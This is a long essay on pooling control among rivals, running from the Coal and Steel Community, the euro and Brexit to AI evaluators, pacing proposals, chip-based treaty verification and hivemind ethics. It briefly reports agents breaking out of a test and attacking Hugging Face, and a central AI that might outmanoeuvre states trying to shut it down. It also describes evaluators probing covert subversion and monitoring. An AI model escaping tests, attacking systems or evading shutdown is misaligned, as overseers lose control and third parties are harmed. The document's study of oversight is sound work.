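France and Germany had fought three wars in seventy years when the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed on 9 May 1950 to place their coal and steel production under a common High Authority. These were the industries that made weapons. In the European Union's *Schuman Declaration May 1950*, he said that pooling them would make war between the two countries "not merely unthinkable, but materially impossible". In 1951, France and Germany signed the treaty creating the European Coal and Steel Community with Belgium, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands.

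The member states gave up some control over tariffs, prices and investment in coal and steel. Their governments appointed independent people to the High Authority, whose decisions were binding, though governments and firms could appeal to a court. The mines and steelworks stayed with their existing owners.

War therefore remained materially possible. The plants were still on national soil, and a government determined to fight could have seized them, as Baruch feared might happen with atomic plants. In practice, the Community combined inspection with a partly shared interest. It made preparations for war harder to hide, since the High Authority could ask firms about their investment plans, and more expensive, because each country's industry came to depend on the others' markets and supplies.

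West Germany had limited autonomy to lose, because the Allies still occupied it and an international authority already supervised the Ruhr, its main industrial region. Joining the European Coal and Steel Community increased its standing by replacing the victors' controls with rules that also bound France. France secured access to German coal and a say in Germany's industrial recovery. The Soviet Union had no comparable reason to accept the Baruch Plan, which would have placed new controls on a country that had not been defeated.

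The Community's contribution to peace is difficult to judge. France and Germany have not fought since, and war between them now seems absurd. But American troops were stationed in Germany, both countries feared the Soviet Union, and both soon belonged to the same military alliance. The Community was probably more important because its institutions became the model for those of the European Union.

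The six governments also kept more control than the Declaration suggested. When unsold coal piled up in 1959, the High Authority asked for emergency powers to limit production, and the national ministers refused. In 1954, the French parliament had rejected a treaty that would have merged the six countries' armies, even though the countries already shared control of the industries that supplied those armies. This may be a discouraging precedent for merging rival AIs, which would resemble merging armies more than sharing industries.

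The treaty that created the European Coal and Steel Community had no withdrawal clause, but its term was limited to fifty years. When it expired in 2002, other European treaties already covered most of the same matters. A fixed term lets an arrangement end without any member having to make the hostile decision to leave.

### The euro, Greece and Brexit

The euro has no such limit. Eleven countries adopted it in 1999, and Greece followed in 2001. Members gave up their own currencies, and with them the power to set interest rates or make their exports cheaper by devaluing. Many of them lost less than this suggests, because Germany's central bank already strongly influenced their interest rates. A common central bank would at least give them a vote. Germany, in return, got a central bank that was independent of governments and committed to stable prices.

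Adopting the euro ended one kind of rivalry, because members could no longer devalue against one another, but it created new conflicts over debt. The treaty fixed the exchange rates between the old currencies and the euro "irrevocably", and no clause describes how a country could give up the euro and remain in the European Union.

After the Greek government admitted in 2009 that it had borrowed far more than it had reported, it needed rescue loans from other eurozone countries and the International Monetary Fund, which demanded deep spending cuts. In June 2015 talks on further loans broke down, and the government called a referendum on the lenders' terms. The European Central Bank then refused to increase its emergency lending to Greek banks, so the government had to close the banks and limit cash withdrawals to 60 euros a day. On 5 July, 61% of voters rejected the terms. Eight days later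 the government accepted a new agreement that was at least as harsh.

Greece still had a parliament, a police force and presses that could print banknotes, but it couldn't prepare to leave the euro without causing the collapse it wanted to avoid. Suppose a Greek with 1,000 euros in the bank thought there was a 25% chance that Greece would leave and that the bank would then convert the deposit into a new currency worth 40% less. The expected loss from leaving the money in the bank was 100 euros, while withdrawing it cost almost nothing. Everyone could make the same calculation, so the possibility of exit was enough to drain the banks. An orderly exit would therefore have needed months of preparation in complete secrecy.

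This weakened Greece in the negotiations, because a sudden exit from the euro would have hurt it far more than its lenders. By then Germany's finance ministry had suggested that Greece might leave the euro for at least five years. The central bank formally belonged to Greece as much as to any other member, but in a crisis control passed to the bank and to the governments with money to lend.

Britain left the European Union under a written procedure, Article 50 of the EU treaty. In force since 2009, it allows a member to leave two years after giving notice, or sooner if both sides agree on terms, and the two sides can extend the period. British voters chose to leave by 52% to 48% in June 2016. The government gave notice in March 2017, and Britain left on 31 January 2020, after three extensions. Most EU rules continued to apply until the end of that year.

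The clause did not make leaving easy. Membership would lapse at the deadline even without an agreement. That outcome would hurt Britain more than the remaining members, so delay mostly favoured them. Britain also couldn't withdraw completely from everything it had shared. Northern Ireland continued to follow many EU rules on goods to avoid border checks on the island of Ireland. But there was never any doubt that Britain could leave, and a European court ruled in 2018 that it could also cancel its notice.

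Article 50 does not explain the whole difference between Greece and Britain. Britain was much larger, did not depend on rescue loans and had kept its own currency, so savers did not have to fear that banks would convert their deposits into a new one. If Britain had adopted the euro, Article 50 would have given it a legal right to leave but would not have stopped a run on its banks. Members of a shared arrangement can probably leave more easily if they keep a working substitute for whatever they share, as Britain did with the pound. An AI company that had handed over its models, data and staff in a merger would have no such substitute.

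### How far these cases apply to AI

These arrangements are all famous, and it is easy to explain their success or failure in hindsight. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the Baruch Plan is close to a single observation, which one large shock could have changed, and they advise learning from the decisions along the way rather than from the outcome. Coe and Vaynman study more cases, chosen to cover different periods and kinds of weapon. They calculate that the arms races in these settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. That makes the trade-off worth taking seriously, but it doesn't mean it caused all of that spending.

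The direction of cause and effect is also unclear. Argentina and Brazil, and France and West Germany, accepted inspection or shared control when their rivalries were already fading or one side had lost a war, while the United States and the Soviet Union refused when theirs was getting worse. The same pattern would appear if such arrangements did little to end rivalries but were easier to create between countries that no longer wanted to fight.

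AI also differs from the technologies covered by the most successful agreements, which limited things that inspectors could count or weigh, such as battleships, missiles and uranium. A trained AI model is a file that its owner can copy in secret and keep anywhere. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, argue that arms control is hardest when a technology's military and civilian uses are difficult to tell apart and the technology is deeply embedded in the rest of the economy. Inspections must then be intrusive to distinguish military from civilian use, and they expose many other secrets because the technology is used in so many places. AI seems to have both properties.

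Zaidi and Dafoe add that once a country can reliably retaliate after a nuclear attack, more bombs bring it little advantage, but that there is no obvious point at which more AI stops being useful. In the numerical example above, a larger prize for cheating raised the minimum level of inspection needed until no agreement was possible.

Unlike ordinary software, the largest AI models have to be trained in big data centres that use a great deal of electricity, and these are about as hard to hide as a battleship under construction. An inspector who only had to confirm how a data centre was being used, without seeing the models inside, would have much the same job as the sensor at the missile plant. Several proposals for verifying AI agreements depend on developing this kind of inspection.

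## What AI companies and governments have accepted or proposed

AI companies have begun to let outside inspectors in, but on narrower terms than Argentina and Brazil accepted from each other. None has joined a body like the Coal and Steel Community's High Authority. OpenAI came closest, with a promise it made in 2018.

### OpenAI's promise to stand aside

In its Charter, first published in April 2018 (Willison, 2026), OpenAI said it would "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did. It would typically do so once the other project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years (Charter text from ETO AGORA).

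This is close to a merger, since OpenAI would have used its staff and computers to pursue another developer's goal. It would also have worked in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where a leader can take every precaution if its only rival joins it.

The promise had gaps. OpenAI would decide for itself whether the other project was safety-conscious, and it would have to know how far along that project was. If OpenAI gave a rival a 55% chance of success within two years and itself 60%, it could say the rival was not going to get there first and keep competing. If the rival made the same promise and was equally optimistic about itself, neither would stop competing.

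In October 2025 OpenAI agreed with the California Attorney General (2025) that its restructured for-profit company would publish the Charter. But OpenAI's April 2026 statement of principles no longer includes the promise to step aside, according to Euronews (2026). Altman wrote that month that AGI has a "ring of power" that "makes people do crazy things", and that the answer is for no one to have the ring. This argument for pluralism is hard to reconcile with a clause that would have given the leading project its nearest competitor's help. A separate AGI clause, under which Microsoft would have lost its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived, also seems to have lapsed in April.

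### Evaluators inside the companies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "employee-like access". They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. He compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks, and thought no promise to slow down could be verified without such evaluators. Altman then pledged the same access at OpenAI.

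On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The accord included a pledge to work with external auditors or evaluators, but set no dates. In December the companies agreed to hire an auditor and form an internal safety-monitoring team by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for technical controls in place by the end of January. The pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

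Anthropic's arrangement is the more open of the two that have started. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had begun work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have desks, company equipment and much the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. METR can publish its findings and Anthropic can't veto them, but Anthropic can require METR to remove certain kinds of sensitive information and decides what counts as sensitive.

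That power mattered almost at once. In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which assesses how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The report states its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that the information "could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

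Coe and Vaynman's trade-off also applies here, between companies. The evidence most likely to convince an outsider that Anthropic's research is, or isn't, speeding up dangerously could also help a competitor. The public has to take METR's word for much of it. This is still better than taking Anthropic's word, because METR has no models to sell and its reputation suffers if it is wrong.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and each has a defined task:

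- Apollo is looking for signs that models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that a team of six will work inside the company for four months.
- METR will search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The two have also provisionally agreed on a test of OpenAI's monitoring systems.
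- Transluce will review how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the length of the project as six weeks.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

The assessors can see unreleased models, source code, training data or monitoring records when their task requires it. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its two reports, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish anything it learned from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

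Critics think this falls well short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have "very narrow scopes", that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees whom OpenAI had recently fired, called the September pledge "an awkward overpromise". OpenAI replied in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no standards yet exist for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme because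 nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but agrees that it doesn't meet the pledge.

Third parties carry out the inspections at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and competitors see only what the inspectors publish, so these schemes do little to make one developer's choices depend on another's. METR could change that because it works in both companies. It could in principle check whether each was keeping to the same limit and tell the other only yes or no, which would expose far less than letting Anthropic's engineers inspect OpenAI. But METR's first published assessment at Anthropic dealt with the speed of research, while its work at OpenAI deals with misbehaviour and monitoring, so it could find that OpenAI's models behave well without learning anything about whether OpenAI was racing.

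### The calls to slow down

Employees began pushing for a slowdown before their employers did. On 28 July 2026, staff at the leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It urged the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, stresses that the letter asked for the means to slow down if that became necessary, not for an immediate slowdown. Willison (2026) later counted 1,324 signatures, including that of Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

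A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, the incident that Törnberg describes. Altman said the incident had forced the company to pause its training, and that developers "may have to pace the rate of AI development". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the companies' position in the same terms as the table in the first section. In its response to the letter, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI accepted that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

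Amodei's September essay went further and called for a slower pace now, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because he thought that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like OpenAI's, but more capable, might be able to take over the entire internet. He also answered a common objection to pauses, that nobody would know what to do with the extra time. He thought the objection was fair in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He argued that by 2026, an extra year or two of studying real models could greatly reduce the risk.

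Under his plan, companies would first admit evaluators. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed. Third, those countries' governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. The second step needs government help even if every company wants it, because an agreement among competitors to hold back their products can break competition law.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned this into five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the most advanced models. Amodei suggests, for example, waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model can help build the next one. He rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.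 These measures would change developers' payoffs through law but keep the developers separate, so they belong with the ordinary remedies in the first section, with inspection added.

Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to the September essay. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist Karpf (2026) did not object to regulation but asked why Amodei should have such a say in it. Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, criticised the November plan more sharply, calling it "regulatory capture", according to "AI leaders beg", an Axios report from December 2026. The term means that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself, usually at the expense of smaller competitors or the public.

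Whether the charge is fair depends on how the law is written. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and a law imposes a 90-day wait between generations of models. If every developer has to wait, the law preserves the six-month lead. If the wait applies only to models more capable than any already on the market, the follower gains about three months per generation and catches up after two. Under either version, an audit that costs every company the same would favour the large ones. Amodei's interest in the outcome is a good reason for somebody else to write the rules, but it doesn't show that a speed limit would be a mistake.

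### How states could check a treaty

American law can't slow a Chinese developer, and so far the American and Chinese governments have only taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Each government would choose what to report over the hotline, but a treaty that limited AI development would need a way to catch a government that lied.

Most proposals for verification start with chips, because the advanced ones needed to train a large model come from a few factories. Those factories could give each chip a registered identity, and owners would have to report every sale or move. Inspectors could then ask to see a random sample. If a country had secretly moved 1% of its million registered chips, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including at least one missing chip.

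Whether that is good enough depends on what the missing chips could do. If each performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and training uses 40% of that, 10,000 chips need about 290 days to reach 10²⁶ operations, the threshold at which California's frontier AI law applies to a model. A sample of 300 would catch a country hiding only 1,000 chips just 26% of the time, but this would matter less because the country would need almost eight years to reach the threshold. This kind of verification gets harder every year, even if nobody cheats more, because better methods reduce the computing needed. If they cut it by a factor of ten, 1,000 chips could train an equally capable model in 290 days, and inspectors would have to check about 3,000 chips to be as sure as before.

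Chips could also help prove where they are. A trusted computer sends a chip a message, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within a thousandth of a second must come from less than 150 kilometres away. This works only if nobody can extract the key and use it somewhere else.

Satellite images can show a data centre's buildings and cooling equipment, and its electricity supply limits how many chips it can run. If each chip and its share of the other equipment uses 1.4 kilowatts, a 100-megawatt site can run at most about 71,000 chips. Inspectors on site could count the chips and see how they are connected. The connections would help them tell whether the chips are used for training, because training a large model usually needs very fast links between thousands of chips, while answering customers' questions doesn't.

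None of this shows what the chips are computing. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally record a fingerprint of the model weights they are working on. The developer would keep a full record of its training, and inspectors would rerun short, randomly chosen stretches to check whether they led from one recorded state to the next. If the declared runs accounted for all the chips' working time, the developer could not have used those chips for a secret run.

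| Method | What it shows | What it misses | What a rival could gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry and location checks | Who has how many chips, and where | Unregistered chips, and what any chip is doing | A measure of the other side's strength, and a list of targets |
| Satellites and electricity records | Large sites and the most they could run | Small or disguised sites | Little that its spies don't already have |
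| Visits to data centres | The number of chips and how they are connected | The software | Hardware designs and weak points in security |
| Checks on training runs | Whether declared work accounts for the chips' time | Work on hidden chips | Training methods, data and possibly the model itself |

The last method would be the most useful and the hardest to accept. To make it easier to accept, a sealed computer could rerun the samples inside the developer's own building and report only whether they pass, as the sensor at the missile plant did for missiles. Each side would have to trust that the device neither leaked secrets nor gave false results. They could build several devices and let each side take apart a random selection, but any design flaw would be in all of them.

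A speed limit on AI research would be harder to verify than a limit on training. When AI agents write code and run small experiments for a developer, the data centre is doing much the same work as when it serves a paying software company. An inspector would need to know what the agents were working on, which a developer would want to hide.

### One international project

A single project could avoid some of these difficulties, as common ownership was meant to do in the Baruch Plan. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed one in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023). Their consortium would develop advanced AI, and its members would share the benefits and ban everyone else in the world from developing it. Any large training run outside the project would be a violation, whatever its purpose.

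A joint AI project would stop the race mainly through a ban on competing projects. The often-suggested "CERN for AI", modelled on the European particle physics laboratory, would lack such a ban, since CERN doesn't prevent others from doing physics. It might produce good safety research that other developers could use, but it would leave the race going and might add another competitor. A national project that merged all the American companies would end the race between them but not the one with China.

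A joint project would still need chip registries and inspections to enforce its monopoly. It would also need a rule for making decisions, which Baruch and Gromyko failed to agree on. Some advocates cite Intelsat as a model. This international satellite organisation began in 1964 with votes in proportion to investment, and the United States held about 61% of the votes at first. That let it join without giving up much control, while other countries got a share in something they couldn't have built alone. China is much closer to the United States in AI than any other member was in satellites, so it would have no reason to accept such terms.

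Oppenheimer's group planned for the possibility that a country would seize the authority's plants on its territory, which other countries would notice. A member of an AI project could copy the model without removing anything, so the other members might not notice. The project could guard against this by encrypting the model and dividing the key so that, for instance, no one could run it without the consent of three of five governments. But the engineers who train the model would still need access to it, and concentrating the world's best AI in one project would make it the best target for theft.

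### Leaving states able to stop the centre

A 2026 proposal for multi-sovereign deterrence aims to keep the advantages of a central body. States would pool control but could still act against the body if it abused its position. The body would fall just short of being a singleton in Bostrom's sense, because it could not prevent every threat to its own supremacy.

Multi-sovereign deterrence resembles Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). The paper argues that a state seeking sole control of superintelligence should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, by cyberattack or, in the extreme, by bombing its data centres, and that this prospect would discourage the attempt. Multi-sovereign deterrence would apply the threat between a common project and its members instead of between rival national projects.

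How many states should have to agree before they can shut the body down? Suppose there are five. If the body goes wrong, each has a 50% chance of recognising it and being willing to act. If the body is behaving properly, each has a 5% chance in any year of wanting to shut it down anyway, by mistake or for its own advantage. Assuming that the states judge independently, the chances are:

| States needed for a shutdown | Chance of stopping a body that has gone wrong | Chance per year of stopping one that hasn't |
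|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 97% | 23% |
| 2 of 5 | 81% | 2.3% |
| 3 of 5 | 50% | 0.1% |

These numbers are invented, but the pattern is general. A threshold of one gives every member a veto of the kind Baruch wanted to abolish, which it could use to extort concessions. Requiring a majority makes a wrongful shutdown very unlikely but leaves an even chance that a bad body won't be stopped in time. Two of five looks like a reasonable compromise here. It would look worse if the states relied on the same information, because a body that could deceive one could probably deceive them all.

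A formal rule matters only if the states can physically carry it out. They could keep power stations, chip supplies or parts of the key under national control, so that they could shut down the central AI without an attack. These controls would become less effective as the AI became more capable, because it might find other supplies or predict which states were about to act. Members that feared this might attack the body while they still could, even if it had done nothing wrong. They might also build their own advanced AI to keep their threat credible, which would restart the race the body was supposed to end.

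### What companies have kept

No AI company is publicly known to have adopted a competitor's goals or given a competitor control over its models. Companies have gone slightly further in letting rivals inspect them. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of safety tests that each had designed and run on the other's models. But the tests measured how the models behaved, which would not tell either company how fast the other was advancing. OpenAI's pause in July was its own decision, and the company could end it without asking anyone. METR, Apollo and the other evaluators can report what they find but can't stop a training run.

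As a modest next step, one company could promise to keep to a published speed limit as long as an evaluator confirmed that its main rivals were doing the same. Fudenberg and Koh's models suggest that this could hold even if the reports were somewhat delayed. It would require evaluators who had equal access to every company and examined the pace of research, and a government willing to exempt the promise from competition law. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

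## Pluralism: what is lost when separate agents become one

AI companies have so far kept nearly all their autonomy, which is unsurprising because they have money and power to lose. It is less obvious why anyone else should mind if the companies gave it up. Most people assume that a world with many separate agents is better than one with a single agent, but two philosophers have argued that people should be open to giving up even their separate minds.

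### The case for a hivemind

Danaher and Petersen (2020), in *In Defence of the Hivemind Society*, use "hivemind" in a broad and a narrow sense. In a broad hivemind, separate agents together form a further agent that matters morally, as a couple or a company arguably does already. In a narrow one, the members have dissolved irrecoverably into the group and have no moral value of their own. The difference is one of degree, and a hivemind can have as few as two members. Danaher and Petersen imagine that a collective like the Borg, the villains of *Star Trek*, comes to Earth and politely invites everyone to join. They argue that accepting could be a good choice.

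Members of a hivemind can have rational unity, which means sharing beliefs, goals and plans, or phenomenological unity, which means sharing experiences. A well-run company has some rational unity and almost no phenomenological unity. Ending an AI race mainly requires rational unity, and shared experience may not produce it. *When Two Become One* (Zohny and Savulescu, 2024) describes Krista and Tatiana Hogan, twins whose brains are joined. Each can report what the other's eyes see, and they seem to taste what the other eats, yet Krista dislikes some of the foods Tatiana eats.

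Danaher and Petersen first argue for keeping an open mind. A white man in Europe in the late 1700s would probably have endorsed slavery, denied women equal rights and condemned homosexuality. Since moral opinion has changed so much, today's may be wrong too, including the Western belief that the individual matters most. That belief is fairly recent, and many Buddhists deny that there is a lasting self. People could also link their minds gradually. They already use their phones to share what they see and think, and a future implant might let a grandmother watch a baby's first steps through a parent's eyes. Each change could look worthwhile by the values people held at the time.

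This shows that individualism might be mistaken but gives little reason to think it is. The examples of moral progress arguably favour individualism, because in each case people came to recognise the claims of individuals whom others had subordinated or condemned. A series of attractive steps can also lead to an outcome that nobody would have chosen at the start, as it did for Alexander's rats when they gave up art.

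Danaher and Petersen then give four reasons to want a hivemind, one of which is intimacy. Even the closest couples cannot get past the barrier between their minds, and linking them could remove it. Danaher and Petersen give two replies to critics who might object that intimacy requires two people. They say that a broad hivemind could leave its members some individuality, and that people who seek intimacy are already trying to break down barriers, so a complete merger would only take this further.

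They also expect a hivemind to solve problems better. People survive by using knowledge that no individual could have built up alone, and some scientific papers now have so many specialised authors that none of them understands the whole paper. Greater rational unity might allow even greater achievements. This argument is probably the most relevant to AI developers, who duplicate one another's work and hide their safety findings from people who could use them. But scientific teams consist of separate people who can check one another's work, so their success is also evidence for keeping some separation.

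Danaher and Petersen's argument from impartiality is more ambitious. They think individualism encourages selfishness and self-serving bias. They draw on the philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued that a person's identity over time consists only in overlapping memories, intentions and other mental states. Parfit found this liberating, and felt closer to other people once he believed it. In a hivemind, everyone would be part of the same agent. Danaher and Petersen call this "a perfected form of impartial altruism".

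In *Merging Minds*, Lyreskog, Zohny and colleagues (2023) say it is unclear how a collective mind would make people more impartial. A hivemind might treat all its members equally and still be ruthless towards outsiders, as a loving family can be. Two hiveminds could race each other to build powerful AI. The argument that merging makes people impartial works only if everyone joins, and even then it is odd to call the result altruism, since no other people would be left to benefit.

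The last argument is about meaning. On most theories, a life is meaningful because of what it feels like, what it achieves, or both, and neither obviously has to belong to a single human being. Robert Nozick thought that people find meaning by connecting with something larger than themselves, and members of a hivemind would do this in an unusually literal way. The hivemind might also outlive its members, as companies outlive their founders.

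### History and consent

Danaher and Petersen answer three objections. One, that people cannot easily abandon individualism, is discussed below with Korsgaard's argument. Another is that communist and nationalist regimes tried putting the group first, and millions of people died. Danaher and Petersen reply that these regimes did not aim to create a single mind, that they used coercion, and that they lacked the technology to overcome people's separate interests.

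The reply about technology is plausible for a complete merger, in which no separate interests would remain. But the gradual route that Danaher and Petersen recommend passes through many partial mergers. These are much closer to the historical cases, because people would still have their own interests while the group's claim to override them grew.

The third objection is that nobody can validly consent to join a hivemind, just as nobody can validly consent to slavery. Danaher and Petersen answer that a slave keeps a sense of self and loses freedom, whereas someone who joins a narrow hivemind loses the self. They think joining is more like voluntary euthanasia, so anyone who accepts that a person can consent to death should accept that a person can consent to merge. They would still want people to try moderate forms before doing anything irreversible.

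A trial may not settle the matter, because it could change the values by which a person judges it. Zohny and Savulescu discuss a possible safeguard, an advance directive in which someone asks to be disconnected if a merger changes their core values. But after the change, the person may no longer want to be disconnected, and doctors would have to choose between the earlier request and the person's present wishes. Zohny and Savulescu do not think advance directives can resolve such cases.

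### Can one person's gain make up for another's loss?

Utilitarianism is the theory that the right action is the one that produces the greatest total well-being. *Separateness of Persons* explains John Rawls's well-known objection that utilitarians apply one person's reasoning to a whole society by "conflating all persons". A sensible person accepts a painful visit to the dentist to avoid worse pain later. But when one person suffers so that another can benefit, nobody receives both the loss and the gain.

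The objection applies to a merged AI that maximises a weighted sum of two parties' utilities. Suppose the AI gives A and B equal weight and must choose between a plan that gives each of them 3 and a plan that gives A 10 and B −3. The totals are 6 and 7, so it chooses the second plan. This would be prudent if A and B were the same person at different times, but they are two people, and B takes a loss without sharing in A's gain.

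A voluntary merger can be defended in a way that utilitarianism in general cannot. If A and B had an equal chance of being the one who gained, each would expect 3.5 from a policy of always choosing the larger total, compared with 3 from equal treatment, so both might agree to the policy beforehand. But this defense applies only to people who agreed and had equal chances, so it would not cover members of the public whose interests two AI companies added to the total without asking.

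The philosopher R. M. Hare, quoted in *Sacrifice and Separate Persons* (2005), thought Rawls's charge was mistaken. He argued that caring equally about everyone means giving equal weight to their interests, which one can do while knowing that they are different people. Nozick's version of the objection echoes Rawls's but is more about respect than concern. Nozick holds that using a person for someone else's benefit does not take enough account of that person's separateness. *The Separateness of Persons and Liberal Theory* points out that hardly anyone denies that people are separate. The dispute is over how much this matters morally.

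Danaher and Petersen do not discuss Rawls's objection, but their view suggests a reply. A complete hivemind would have only one subject, who would receive both the gain of 10 and the loss of 3. Imposing a loss on one part to benefit another would then be no worse than one person going to the dentist. If such a merger is possible, the reply seems right. It does not apply to a broad hivemind, whose members remain separate, or to a merger of AIs. Merging two companies' AIs would not merge their employees, customers or fellow citizens, so any loss the AI imposed would still fall on particular people.

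### One body, one agent

In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency* (1989), Christine Korsgaard defended separateness differently, in reply to Parfit. She accepted, for the sake of argument, that no deep fact makes someone the same person over time. But she argued that people must still think of themselves as single agents, because each has only one body to act with. If the two halves of a person's brain sent contradictory orders to the limbs, neither would get anything done, so they have to reach a decision somehow.

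Zohny and Savulescu describe a boy whose brain had been surgically separated into two halves. When researchers asked each half about his future career, one wanted to be a racing driver and the other a draughtsman, but he had only one working life to plan, however many minds he had.

Korsgaard accepted that agents come in different sizes. People who share a territory have a pressing need to form a state, which is an agent because its members have agreed on a way to make decisions. She also conceded that the human body is the basic unit of action only with present technology, but she thought this harmless because something has to act and live a life whatever the technology.

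Danaher and Petersen use this concession to argue that if technology could join bodies, or remove the practical need for each body to have its own agent, Korsgaard's argument would no longer favour individuals. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks human beings must stay separate for ever. They also point to people such as the philosopher Galen Strawson, who says he has no strong sense of being the same self over time. That is less convincing, because Korsgaard's argument concerns what people need in order to act, and Strawson still has to decide what to do with his one body. Finally, they reply that a hivemind could itself be a larger individual, so it would keep many of the things people value about individualism. But it might also keep individualism's selfishness and bias, which would undercut the argument from impartiality.

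Korsgaard's reasoning also suggests how much unity is necessary. Two people with linked minds in different cities would still have two bodies, and each would have to avoid traffic that the other could not see. They would need to decide jointly only when acting separately would defeat them both. Similarly, AI developers who face a common danger need a common way to decide how fast to go, but don't need to agree on everything else.

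### Domination, privacy and responsibility

Partial mergers leave separate people who can harm one another, a problem that a complete merger might avoid. Zohny and Savulescu imagine a patient, Sarah, connected to her partner by electrodes. Whenever she doubts the relationship, he secretly alters her brain activity with a weak electric current to strengthen her attachment to him. She thinks her feelings have changed naturally. In a deeper merger, one mind might decide everything the pair said and did, leaving the other "locked out". Zohny and Savulescu add that such abuse could be easier to prove than ordinary coercion if the law required the device to show its users how it was being used.

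Losing mental privacy might do damage even if nobody abused the link or punished dissenters. People often hold a doubt for some time before they are ready to defend it. If the rest of the group could notice and answer every doubt as it formed, fewer members would develop a serious objection.

Responsibility would be harder to assign. Lyreskog and colleagues ask what should happen if two people link their minds, do something wrong and then disconnect. The two might be responsible as a pair or as individuals, or perhaps nobody is responsible, because the agent that acted no longer exists. Most philosophical accounts of joint action require the participants to intend to act together, but people with linked minds might not. In an experiment by Ramakrishnan and colleagues, monkeys jointly moved a virtual arm without knowing of one another.

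Lyreskog and colleagues tentatively suggest that a merged mind should count as one individual if it can't be separated again, and that otherwise its members should answer for whatever they intended or could have foreseen. Under this rule, two companies that merged their AIs might both have to answer for an accident, because neither could say that the other's AI had caused it and both could have foreseen that it was possible.

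Large networks also need a computer, which Lyreskog and colleagues call the Organizer, to combine the members' contributions. With thousands of members, perhaps no one would know why the group had reached a decision or how much each view had counted. The members would seem to be governing themselves, but the Organizer would determine much of what the group decided.

Zohny and Savulescu, who also co-wrote *Merging Minds*, argue that ordinary medical ethics can handle these problems as long as each person still has identifiable interests. For instance, if one partner wants to leave a merger and the other doesn't, it is unclear why anyone should have to keep sharing their experiences. But they had two consenting patients in mind, and their approach would be much harder to apply to a network of thousands, where nobody could tell whose interests a decision had served.

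### Variety for its own sake

John Stuart Mill defended "different experiments of living" in *Of Individuality as One of the Elements of Well-Being*, a chapter of *On Liberty* (1859). The title suggests that individuality is part of a good life, but Mill also argued for variety on practical grounds, since people make mistakes and need to compare different ways of living to find out what works. A merger might address one of these concerns but not the other.

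Anyone who thinks something would be missing even if a merged agent never made a mistake values pluralism for itself, not only as a protection against mistakes. The loss might be the variety of human lives, or relationships that only separate people can have. Danaher and Petersen admit that individualism is a source of responsibility, care, courage and charity. A mind that contained everyone could not be charitable, because there would be no one else to receive the charity.

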